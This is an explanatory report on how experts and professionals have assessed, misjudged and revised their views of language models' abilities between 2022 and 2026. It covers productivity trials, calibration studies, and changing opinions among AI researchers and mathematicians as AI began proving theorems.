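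In the researchers' model, radiologists who only gave the AI's reading too little weight would lose part of its benefit, but treating that reading as independent of their own can make the AI's help harmful. The researchers conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, a hospital would do best to give most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

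Agarwal and colleagues do not say whether the radiologists reasoned badly about probabilities or reasoned well from a wrong idea of how the AI worked. Only the second would be a misjudgment of the tool. Radiologists also do not always discount AI. *The Scaling Paradox* cites a study by Bernstein and colleagues in which wrong AI outputs led radiologists to wrong diagnoses in cases they would otherwise have got right. GPT-4 gave the consultants a fluent argument for its answer, while the classifier gave the radiologists a percentage. This difference may partly explain why some consultants trusted GPT-4 too much and the radiologists discounted the classifier.

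### Programmers who felt faster

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested whether programmers can tell how much AI helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which involved 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects. They had worked on their project for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks that needed doing and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI for each task, with equal odds. When AI was allowed, the programmers usually used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

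For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the programmers expected to need 76 minutes with it, and after the study they estimated that they had needed 80. The measured average was 119 minutes. The researchers also asked outside experts to predict the result, giving them detailed information about the study and the projects. Machine learning specialists expected 62 minutes and economists expected 61. The programmers, who knew the projects, came closer than the specialists who knew how AI systems are built, but all three groups expected AI to save time when it actually slowed the work down.

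On tasks where AI was allowed, programmers could still choose not to use it. If they had known which tasks it would slow down, they could have skipped it there and lost little or no time overall. The slowdown suggests that the programmers often used AI where it didn't help. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% more time. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. They warned that several were specific to this setting, so the result does not mean that AI slows programmers in general.

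The programmers reported their own working times, so they had seen the figures that revealed the slowdown, but they never saw the same task done both with and without AI. A person who finishes a job in two hours with AI has to imagine how long it would have taken without it. According to *The Scaling Paradox*'s summary of a theoretical paper by De Véricourt and Gurkan, people who supervise a machine can stay unsure indefinitely whether it is better than they are, partly because they don't experiment enough to find out.

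People can also be wrong about how much they use AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost no participants said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% did so when they had the chance. More than a fifth used it to work out which day comes two days after Monday. These were simple everyday tasks, so the result may not apply to skilled work.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that carry out a whole programming task themselves. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported on 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten programmers who had taken part in the first trial, AI now appeared to cut working time by 18% (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 newcomers, it appeared to cut time by 4% (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include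 zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group.

The researchers do not trust these figures much, because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI and some refused to join. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back certain tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that he thought AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. If such programmers were right about those tasks, the trial missed the work where AI saved the most time. METR therefore thinks the true saving was probably larger than the measured one, and that AI was speeding programmers up by early 2026, but it calls the data very weak evidence of how much. That argument relies partly on programmers' own estimates, the kind that had been so wrong a year earlier.

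Tools have improved further since then. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot compared two AI tools, so it can't show how either compares with working without AI. But it gives another reason not to quote the 19% slowdown as a fact about programmers today. The belief that AI saves programmers time may have become true because the tools changed, without programmers correcting their earlier misjudgment.

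Time saved is also only one measure of usefulness. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked how much more value they created with AI, because people who have AI take on different work. A researcher might build an interactive data display that would not have been worth the effort before. According to O'Reilly, respondents said they created 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The difference between value and time does not explain the errors in the 2025 trial's estimates, which were explicitly about time.

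The 2025 trial recorded professionals' opinions before and after they had used a tool for real work. Their estimate of the time saved fell from 24% to 20%, which is a revision in the right direction but too small to call a swing. The experiments with consultants and radiologists measured how well people used a tool, not how their opinion of it changed over months. All three studies are evidence that professionals misjudge AI or misuse its advice, but not that they alternate between admiring it and dismissing it.

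### Skill and knowing its limits

To decide whether to follow an AI's advice, people have to compare its judgment with their own, so those who are wrong about their own ability will make poor use of even an accurate tool. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, separated this self-knowledge from skill. They showed 732 online participants 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. Some participants also saw an AI system's estimate for half of the photographs. These participants knew that the system was better than the average person but not as good as the best.

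The researchers defined ability as the share of faces a participant put on the right side of 50%. Confidence in an answer was the probability the participant gave to the side they chose, so answers of 80% and 20% both counted as 80% confidence. Calibration was the negative of the absolute difference between average confidence and the share of correct answers. Someone who is 75% confident on average and right 65% of the time has a calibration of −0.10. A perfectly calibrated person scores 0, which even a poor judge of faces can do if their average confidence is as low as their accuracy.

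Among participants working alone, 79.5% were overconfident, and average confidence was 10.6 percentage points higher than average accuracy. AI help raised accuracy by about 7 points, from a base of 65.5%. Yet 68% of the people who had this help still did worse than they would have by copying the AI every time.

Among equally calibrated people, those whose ability was one standard deviation higher gained about 2 points less from AI, since they had less to learn from it. Among equally able people, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 1.4 points more. Calibration made no detectable difference when people worked alone. Overconfident participants lost most on the faces the AI got right, presumably because they overruled it, while underconfident participants lost most on the faces it got wrong.

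These participants were not professionals, and guessing ages takes no training, but the result suggests why expertise may not protect people from misusing AI. Years of practice can make people better at their work without making them better at judging when they are likely to be wrong. Experts who have the skill but not that judgment would belong to the group that gained least from AI in this experiment.

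### Predicting one answer at a time

Caplin and colleagues told their participants how good the AI was, but professionals usually have to work that out for themselves. The most direct way to test whether they can is to show them a question, ask how likely a model is to get it right, and then check. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini built a public game that does this, *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (2023). He explained that many people speak confidently about what language models can and cannot do, but that he suspected most of them didn't know what current models could do.

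The game has 28 questions and scores each prediction by log-loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the player gave to what happened, so lower scores are better. A player who says 90% scores 0.11 if right and 2.30 if wrong. Answering 50% every time guarantees a score of 0.69. Carlini's results page lists other players' average score on each question, and it is worse than 0.69 on all but two, the capital of France and a problem in integration by parts. The average over all 28 questions is 1.40.

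The players may have had a fair idea of what GPT-4 could do but a very poor idea of how reliable their own predictions were. That could explain why they scored worse than guessing, because log-loss penalizes overconfidence severely. If a player predicts correctly four times out of five but always claims to be 99.9% sure, each miss adds 6.9 to the total and the average is 1.38, almost the same as the real players' score. If this player had claimed to be 80% sure each time, the average would have been 0.50, comfortably better than guessing.

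Carlini's players were visitors to a website, and nobody checked their expertise. He was also interested in questions with surprising answers, which make prediction look harder than it is in everyday work. He warned that newer models would probably behave very differently.

Some newer tests of this kind ask the AI systems to predict their own results. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,140 short programming tasks, in which each model estimated its probability of success before trying. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most were somewhat better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found a larger gap in AI agents, some of which predicted success 77% of the time but succeeded 22% of the time. Estimates made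 before the work began tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work did, though not always significantly. Agents gave the most realistic estimates when asked to look for bugs. A professional who is unsure whether a model can do a task therefore can't rely on the model's own answer.

A model's internal activity may hold better information about where it will fail. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) predicted success on mathematics and programming problems by applying a simple statistical formula to a model's internal activity before it began its answer. The difficulty measured this way differed systematically from human judgments of difficulty. If that holds generally, experts too will be misled when they judge what is hard for a model by what is hard for people.

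METR's 2025 trial came close to testing professionals in this way, because the programmers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. But they did each task only once, either with or without AI, so the researchers could check the predicted savings only on average, not for each task.

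## How have AI researchers changed their minds about language models?

AI researchers often publish their opinions of language models, so readers can compare their views before and after a particular result. Douglas Hofstadter, François Chollet and Andrej Karpathy all changed their assessments noticeably between 2022 and 2026. Only Hofstadter's change comes close to a swing between awe and dismissal. Chollet and Karpathy raised their opinions after the systems improved.

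### Hofstadter: fried eggs and a tsunami

Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist whose 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* drew many people into AI, had long thought little of language software. In a 2018 essay, he wrote that Google Translate "doesn't even know that words stand for things", a line David Brooks quoted in his 2023 New York Times column *Human Beings Are Soon Going to Be Eclipsed*.

In June 2022 The Economist published Douglas Hofstadter's essay *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*. He and a colleague had asked OpenAI's GPT-3 absurd questions. When they asked for the date of Egypt's second trip across the Golden Gate Bridge, GPT-3 answered 13 October 2017. It also replied that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast. Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless" and concluded that GPT-3 had no concepts at all. The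 ability model predicts this inference, since a person who gave such answers in earnest would understand very little.

The answers depended partly on the prompt. GPT-3 continued whatever text a user supplied, and after a series of questions with straight answers, the most likely continuation was another straight answer. In *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, users first told the model that some questions might be nonsense and that it should answer those with "yo be real". It then gave that reply to many absurd questions. In one user's test it also gave that reply to a sensible question about President Harding's great-grandparents, so he doubted that it could tell nonsense from a sensible question it couldn't answer.

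Another participant pointed out that the warning made the task much easier. He guessed that a model should put the chance that a question is nonsense at about 1 in 10,000 without the warning and about 1 in 3 with it. To become 80% sure that a question is nonsense, the model would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 40,000 without the warning, but only 8 with it. Someone who understands bridges and countries has strong enough evidence to do without the warning. The new prompt therefore showed that Hofstadter had understated what GPT-3 could do, but not that GPT-3 understood the questions. ChatGPT, released that November, reportedly handled Hofstadter's examples without a warning.

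A year after the essay, in an interview posted on 29 June 2023, Kim's *Doug Hofstadter*, Hofstadter described the terror of "an oncoming tsunami" and said that his core beliefs were collapsing. In 2022 he had thought machine consciousness was at least decades away. Now he felt he had to accept that the systems' words had meaning, and that there was perhaps some thinking and some degree of consciousness behind them. He thought machines might eclipse people in five years, or in twenty.

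He credited his change of mind to a series of advances, starting with the defeats of chess and Go champions, then translation, answers to difficult questions, and poetry. He was also astonished that deep thinking could come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction. The model had changed too, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March. He still noticed foolish errors, such as ChatGPT's "proof" that every number of the form 3*n* + 1 is odd (4 is not), but he now treated them as occasional lapses that were becoming rarer.

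Hofstadter's change of mind was less sudden than it looked. The writer Gwern, who publicised the interview in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* (2023), noted that Hofstadter had been saying such things privately since at least 2014. Hofstadter's alarm also did not end his contempt. About ten days after the interview appeared, The Atlantic published his response to a text that GPT-4 had written in his voice. He called the text "a travesty from top to bottom", according to The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023). In the same essay, quoted in Mill's *Hofstadter on LLMs* (2023), he described such models as "repellent and threatening to humanity".

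In July 2025 Gary Marcus published, in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, a letter that Hofstadter had sent to a reader who believed that chatbots were becoming conscious. Hofstadter said he had received dozens of similar emails. He found the chatbots' writing about consciousness "empty and flat", with nothing in it that resembled genuine thinking. He warned the reader about people's tendency to see understanding in a program's words, called the Eliza effect after a simple 1960s chatbot.

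Hofstadter therefore went from doubting that there is thought behind the words to partly believing it, then back to something like doubt. Models had improved since 2023, so worse performance can't explain the last change. But he was judging one kind of text that correspondents had chosen to send him, and the letter does not discuss whether machines will surpass people. He had combined fear with scorn in July 2023, so he may have been as frightened of machines in 2025 as he was then.

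### Chollet: a test built to resist memory

Chollet published his first ARC puzzles in 2019. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people find this easy. Chollet believed that language models stored millions of small programs absorbed from text and retrieved whichever one fitted the prompt, so they would fail at anything truly new. The scores fitted this prediction, with GPT-3 getting 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o getting 5% in 2024. In June 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had set back progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) by five to ten years, partly because language models had crowded out other research.

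On 20 December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet called this "a genuine breakthrough" and said that all intuition about AI would need updating. But he said o3 was not AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks. He expected it to score perhaps under 30% on his next set of puzzles, and a smart person to score over 95%.

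Under the ability model, success on a task that people find easy is weak evidence. But Chollet took success on these puzzles as strong evidence because he judged their difficulty by the record of earlier AI systems, which had failed them for years, rather than by how hard people find them.

How much of his earlier view Chollet had to give up depends on what o3 was. He admitted he was speculating, but he supposed that it searched through many possible chains of reasoning, probably with another model to evaluate them. He treated it as a new kind of system, which let him keep his opinion of older language models. An OpenAI researcher described the o-series that day as "just" a language model trained further by reinforcement learning, meaning by trial and reward. If that is right, Chollet had underestimated what a language model could become, though he could still say that making GPT-4 bigger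 would not have been enough.

OpenAI had trained the o3 model that Chollet praised in December on 75% of the public ARC training puzzles, and its higher score took 1,024 attempts at each task. The public never got to use that version. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was different, and it scored only 53% at medium effort. On 6 January 2025, Chollet wrote on Bluesky that people did not appreciate how simple the first ARC test was. This was less enthusiastic than his December report but consistent with it, since the report had already warned that passing the test did not amount to AGI.

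AI systems beat Chollet's next set of puzzles in less than two years. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85% in the results of December 2026. The best scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. GPT-6.2 Astra also reached 100% on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3, though only with a special setup. Chollet wrote in 2024 that AGI would have arrived when nobody could devise tasks that were easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that standard, AGI had not arrived by October 2026, when GPT-6 Astra did much worse than people on simple questions about photographs and video clips.

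Republishing old remarks can also make an expert appear to have changed his mind. In October 2026, TechRadar ran Chollet's complaint about OpenAI in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026). A reader who saw only the headline could mistake the complaint, which he made six months before o3, for a judgment of 2026 models.

### Karpathy: from handwriting to delegation

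Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, judged language models mainly by trying to program with them. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the industry was pretending AI agents were amazing when their output was "slop". He thought it would take about a decade to make agents work like employees. He had just written nanochat, a compact program for training a small chatbot, mostly by hand, because agents kept misunderstanding its unusual code.

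On 26 December he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. He later said that he had written about 80% of his code himself in November, with some automatic completion, but was leaving about 80% to agents by December. In February 2026 he said that coding agents had basically only started working in December. He still complained about their wrong assumptions and overcomplicated code.

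Newer models had come out in between, Claude Opus 4.5 from Anthropic in late November and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI in December. Karpathy had also practised more with agents, so his own skill may explain part of the difference. The best comparison is with his own project, nanochat. Agents couldn't handle its code the previous autumn, but in March 2026 he trusted them with it, publishing a system in which they ran experiments on nanochat unattended.

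Karpathy's opinion of language models may have changed less during 2025 than his remarks suggest. When he coined the phrase "vibe coding" that February for letting a model write a program without reading the code, he recommended it only for throwaway weekend projects, and nanochat was not one. His forecast of a decade was for agents that could replace an employee, which is much more than writing most of a programmer's code. The way he worked certainly changed in December. People can misjudge how much time AI saves them, as METR's 2025 trial found, but they can more easily observe how much code they delegate to it.

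### Language models at chess

Chess allows a cleaner comparison because the rules and the measure of success stay the same while the model and the prompt vary. Early versions of ChatGPT captured their own pieces and returned lost ones to the board, and many observers concluded that language models could not play chess.

In September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model designed to complete text rather than chat. When users gave it the written record of a chess game and had it supply the next move, it played like a decent club player. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher estimated its rating at about 1750, although it made an illegal move in 16% of its games. The chat version of GPT-3.5 was much worse at chess, and so was GPT-4, even though it was better at almost everything else.

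The prompt accounted for some of this difference. In November 2024 the blogger Dynomight found that GPT-4o, which normally played chess very badly, improved a great deal when instructed to repeat the whole game before choosing a move and given a few examples. Repeating the moves made the conversation more like a game record. Anyone who saw GPT-4o play without this help would have underestimated it.

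In June 2025 newspapers reported that ChatGPT had lost to a 1979 chess program for the Atari 2600 games console. Robert Caruso, the engineer who set up the game, said that ChatGPT confused rooks with bishops and kept losing track of the pieces, even after he switched from Atari's icons to standard notation. The story was true but concerned one chatbot in one informal game. In August OpenAI's o3 won a tournament for language models on Google's Kaggle platform without losing a game. ChatGPT's paying users could choose o3 at the time, so the product ridiculed for losing to the Atari also offered the model that won the tournament.

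Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, guessed from the tournament's final that o3 played at about 1200. If his guess and Acher's estimate were on the same scale, the 2023 model would average 0.96 points a game against the 2025 one. The comparison is rough, but it shows that a model's age can be a poor guide to its strength at a particular task. Kaggle has since turned the tournament into a rating list, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led in February 2026. Like the Swedish rating list, it covers only games between programs.

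### The disappointing launch of GPT-5

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, the day of that tournament's final. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared using the model to talking to an expert with a doctorate in any subject. One chart in the launch presentation showed a taller bar for 52.8% than for 69.1%. Users soon posted maps GPT-5 had drawn with invented American states, and a conversation in which it counted three b's in "blueberry". Many commentators treated these as signs that progress was stalling.

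Some of the errors came from GPT-5's router, which sent each question to either a fast model or a slower one that reasoned first. Altman said the day after launch that the router had broken down for part of launch day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Other complaints had little to do with ability. People missed the warmer tone of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had withdrawn but soon restored for paying customers.

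GPT-5's measured performance was in line with the earlier trend. METR estimated that it could complete, half the time, programming tasks that take a skilled person about two and a quarter hours, compared with about an hour and a half for o3, released in April. People had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 because of the name, but OpenAI had already released much of the improvement under other names, including o3. By the end of September, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was crediting GPT-5 with a key step in one of his proofs, and Karpathy changed his mind three months later.

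Public opinion of language models fell in August and recovered by the winter, but that doesn't show that many experts changed their minds, because nobody asked the same group of experts the same question throughout. Marcus had expected GPT-5 to disappoint and said so loudly when it did. The people who praised coding agents in December were often not the ones who had mocked the blueberry answer.

An observer can also judge a model's intelligence and usefulness separately instead of giving one overall verdict. In *AI #197*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judged GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways. He continued to use Claude Opus 5.5 for most of his work.

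### Experts who held steady

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute and a former student of Hofstadter's, has remained sceptical without dismissing the results. "There are die-hard AI haters, but I'm not one of them," she told Riley (2026) in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*. Her essay *Jagged Intelligence*, published by The Yale Review in June 2026, treats the systems' uneven capability as evidence about what kind of intelligence they have.

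Mitchell argues that one skill often predicts similar skills in people, but may not in language models. When researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple word problems, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average, the models did substantially worse. Mitchell concludes from such failures that any internal models of the world these systems have are not like ours. She therefore distrusts exams designed for people, which assume that the candidate has not memorised much of the internet. She also distrusts forecasts about jobs based on test scores. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, and ten years later there was a shortage of them.

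Her argument is strong against anyone who reads a model's exam result as they would a student's, but we can learn less from it about how capable the systems are. Deep Blue beat Kasparov with a method nothing like his. Several of her examples also come from older models, including GPT-4, so they don't show how often the models of 2026 make such mistakes.

Mitchell has revised some of her views. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (July 2026), the mathematician Steven Strogatz read her a remark she had made in about 2021, that machines could not transfer their brilliance beyond the domain they had been trained on. She replied that she had been discussing a program that played an Atari game. She said that language models learn from nearly everything, so it was hard to say what would count as transfer. She "never would've dreamed" that training on human language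 and images could achieve so much, and she considered it creative when an AI system connected two areas of mathematics to solve an old problem.

If Mitchell can attribute any success to training data that nobody outside the company has seen, it is hard to say what result would prove her wrong. When Strogatz asked what would count as evidence of understanding, she answered that there were too many kinds of understanding for a single test. One of her main arguments is easier to check, because she would lose it if small changes to a question stopped causing failures.

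The statistician Michael I. Jordan has been consistent for a different reason. He called superintelligence a science-fiction term in an October 2026 interview, *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), and has objected to the label "artificial intelligence" since at least 2019. He argues largely about vocabulary and how technology enters an economy, so higher test scores give him little reason to reconsider.

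Aaronson has been consistently optimistic. *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) describes an email debate in which Pinker, Marcus, Hofstadter and the computer scientist Ernest Davis were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while Aaronson and the blogger Scott Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. In September 2026, he wrote in *LLMs and self-referentiality* (Aaronson, 2026) that AI systems now outperformed most people at most intellectual tasks "that are well-defined enough to judge". He had a stake in AI's success, having worked on AI safety at OpenAI from 2022, but events have supported his view.

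As a young reader of Hofstadter, he had thought that the secret of intelligence would have a lot to do with self-reference, a system's capacity to represent itself. He too had to give up his idea, because the models could discuss themselves and, he wrote, nobody had needed to build this in.

Aaronson and Mitchell may disagree less about what the models can do than about how much human work is defined well enough to judge. Mitchell thinks most jobs require people to connect tasks and adapt to surprises, which tests of separate tasks don't measure.

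### Watching the peak or the floor

The division in Aaronson's email debate resembles a pattern that Coey (2026) proposes in *On Jaggedness*, in which optimists about AI's capabilities tend to judge it by its best performance and pessimists by its worst. The best performance has kept improving, while every model so far has made basic mistakes somewhere, so the two groups also disagree about the speed of progress. He adds that the worst performance is a late indicator, because by the time an uneven system matches people on its worst task, it will be far ahead of them on most others.

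Coey offers no data for this observation. It fits the 2022 debate but not Hofstadter in 2023, who mentioned the absurd proof and was terrified anyway. It also fits Chollet badly. He has spent years designing tasks that expose models' weaknesses, and o3 impressed him because it did well on them. Even where the pattern holds, the opinion may cause the habit, since someone who already doubts language models has a reason to collect their blunders.

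Case histories like these can disprove a universal rule, but they can't show how common a tendency is. Hofstadter, Chollet and Karpathy attract attention partly because they changed their minds in public. If 2,000 researchers comment on AI and only 1% ever reverse themselves, a reader who sees only those 20 cases would think reversal was normal. To estimate the rate, a researcher would have to choose the experts before reading their statements.

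## How did mathematicians' judgments change as AI began to prove theorems?

Mathematicians can check an AI system's successes more easily than most experts can, because a proof either holds or has a gap, and software can often determine which. The best-known such program, Lean, checks every step of a proof once someone has written it in a formal language. A reader can therefore compare what mathematicians thought of AI on a given date with what it could prove. Between 2024 and December 2026, the mathematicians who left the clearest records came to think more highly of AI and did not lower their opinions again.

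### A mediocre graduate student

Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried ChatGPT almost as soon as it came out. In an Atlantic interview reposted by the UCLA Faculty Association (2024), he recalled giving it difficult problems and getting "pretty silly results". He said the answers were coherent and used the right words but had very little depth.

In September 2024, Tao tried OpenAI's o1, which reasoned at length before answering, on a hard problem in complex analysis. It needed many hints to reach a correct, well-written solution, did not come up with the key ideas itself, and made some serious mistakes. Tao compared the experience to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent" graduate student. After the phrase went viral, he complained that people had misinterpreted it as saying that o1 was equivalent to a graduate student in every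 way. He called o1 a "static simulation" of a graduate student, whereas a real one remembers earlier meetings and improves over the year.

In the same post, Tao guessed that one or two more rounds of improvement, together with tools such as proof checkers, might be enough to produce a competent student that could help significantly with research. This forecast held up well. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), he called 2025 the year when AI "really started being useful for many different tasks". Nicholson (2026) reports in *AI Is Ready for Primetime in Math and Theoretical Physics* that by March 2026 Tao considered current models "ready for primetime". Nicholson was writing on OpenAI's forum, and the company had an interest in the contrast with 2024, but Tao's opinion had risen at each step.

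### Ten solutions that already existed

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website as open or solved. "Open" means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems changed from open to solved in the twenty months to August 2025, although mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier. Anyone who searched the literature hard enough could expect to find published solutions to more of the problems still listed as open.

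In October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney found one such solution with the help of a language model. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, then posted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more, according to *AI and Math State of the Art*. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, made similar claims. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found ten existing papers that Bloom hadn't known about and had proved nothing new. Weil deleted his post, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the episode embarrassing.

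The correction was a good reason for mathematicians to check OpenAI's announcements more carefully, but not to think less of GPT-5, which had found papers that the curator of the list had missed. Nobody surveyed mathematicians before and after, so it is unclear how far the episode lowered their opinion of AI. People did remember it, and *AI and Math State of the Art* calls it "the cautionary case".

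New solutions followed within about three months. In January 2026 Tao wrote that AI had solved problem 728 more or less by itself, and that as far as anyone knew the result was not in the literature. Scientific American, drawing on a web page that Tao had started, reported that AI tools had helped reclassify about 100 problems as solved since October. Most of this help was still literature search, but in many cases models had combined known theorems into new or improved solutions, often in conversation with a mathematician. In at least two cases, a model had produced an original proof with little human input.

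In May 2026 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solved only 9 of the 353 Erdős problems it tried, or 2.5%. A mathematician who picked one of those problems at random would almost certainly have seen the system fail.

### A bet conceded three years early

In March 2025, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, made a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, an AI entrepreneur. Litt bet that by 2030 AI would not be able to write number theory papers on its own that were as good as those published in 2025 in the Annals of Mathematics, one of the field's top journals. Litt would judge the outcome. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that he risked $750 to win $250. At those odds he would break even if AI had a 25% chance of succeeding, so he presumably thought the chance was lower. He thought it quite likely, though, that AI would help with such a paper.

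That July, AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Mathematicians who had dismissed the models as too error-prone to be useful began trying them. Willison (2025) quotes Litt's warning that month against "over-indexing on recent (amazing) progress". Litt pointed out that good research takes months or years, and he listed possible obstacles such as long-term planning and consistency, though he allowed that some or all of these might soon be overcome.

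In February 2026 a group of mathematicians ran a test called First Proof, which gave AI companies and anyone else a week to prove ten lemmas (intermediate results) from the group's unreleased papers. OpenAI thought six of its model's ten proofs were probably correct, but mathematicians soon found possible holes in one. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports five correct proofs for OpenAI and six for Google DeepMind, with some disagreement over one of Google's. Each company's model solved several problems that the other's couldn't. Most of the entries from all participants were convincing nonsense, but Litt said the performance was better than he had expected.

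He wrote that month that he now expected to lose his bet, so his estimate of AI's chance had risen from below 25% to above 50%. In the passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), he also said that he had misjudged what existing models could do. He thought this had shown more in the tone of his comments than in their content, which was largely cautious. Readers who went by his tone could have come away more dismissive of AI than his claims were.

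Aaronson's *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* reports that GPT-5.5 Pro solved Erdős's 1946 unit distance problem in May. The problem is to find the largest possible number of pairs among *n* points in a plane that are exactly one unit apart. Erdős had conjectured that this number grows barely faster than *n*, but for infinitely many *n* there are arrangements with more than *n*^1.014 such pairs. Gowers said he would have recommended the paper without hesitation if a person had submitted it to the Annals. Litt called it the first result produced autonomously by AI that he found interesting in itself, rather than as a sign of what was coming.

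On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more results, each solving or making substantial progress on a long-standing problem. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes the company's estimate that finding all ten would have cost customers about $2,000. Litt conceded the bet within days. No AI system had yet met its exact terms, but he expected one to do so very soon.

Litt explained his mistake to Be Giant in terms that closely resemble the ability model. He had imagined that a system able to produce one Annals paper could produce any Annals paper, but now called that "definitely not true". The models' good work covered only a small part of what mathematicians do. In 2025 he had also noticed that the models seemed to know everything. A person with that much knowledge would almost certainly be doing very good mathematics, and the models weren't, so he concluded that they lacked other necessary abilities. Some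 of these abilities turned out to be easier to acquire than he had expected. Others turned out to be unnecessary because the models could compensate with strengths that no person has.

### From October to the Riemann hypothesis

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released solutions or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, called that day one of the biggest in mathematical history. The release included proofs that certain puzzles are very hard to solve even approximately (the Unique Games Conjecture) and that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory. OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September.

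Aaronson published some of the messages his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had sent him that night. She had worked towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as he had known her. She said the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, and that many of its citations were irrelevant. She also said that it invented "a completely new bizarre code" and that there was a lot to learn "from the aliens". She was judging the mathematics and the writing separately. A person who could prove the conjecture could probably also explain the proof to another specialist, but the AI system had proved it without doing so. When she asked Astra to state two of the key claims properly, it assembled them from statements scattered across the paper.

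Other specialists were also astonished. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected what its hosts called the community's "gut feeling" in the days after the release. Roman Sauer found that a favourite trick he had used in a recent paper appeared in the solutions to two very different problems. "I am stunned," he wrote. Tim Santens had considered one of the results "complete science fiction". These people chose to write in, so their reactions can't show what the average mathematician thought.

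*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined the whole batch four days after its release. OpenAI had described 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. It had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues considered normal in frontier mathematics. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on about 9% of them. If every problem had the same chance, someone who gave it five would have a 61% chance of seeing it make no progress on any of them. Two mathematicians could therefore test the same model on similar problems and honestly disagree about whether it was useful.

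The result that had seemed like science fiction to Santens was a step towards the Riemann hypothesis of 1859. A certain function is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, and the hypothesis is that all the points where it equals zero, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. Mathematicians had long known that these points lie less than ½ from the line, and OpenAI's model proved that they lie within ⅜ of it. At a dinner on 19 November, someone asked Aaronson whether an AI proof of the full hypothesis was still several years away, and he replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more.

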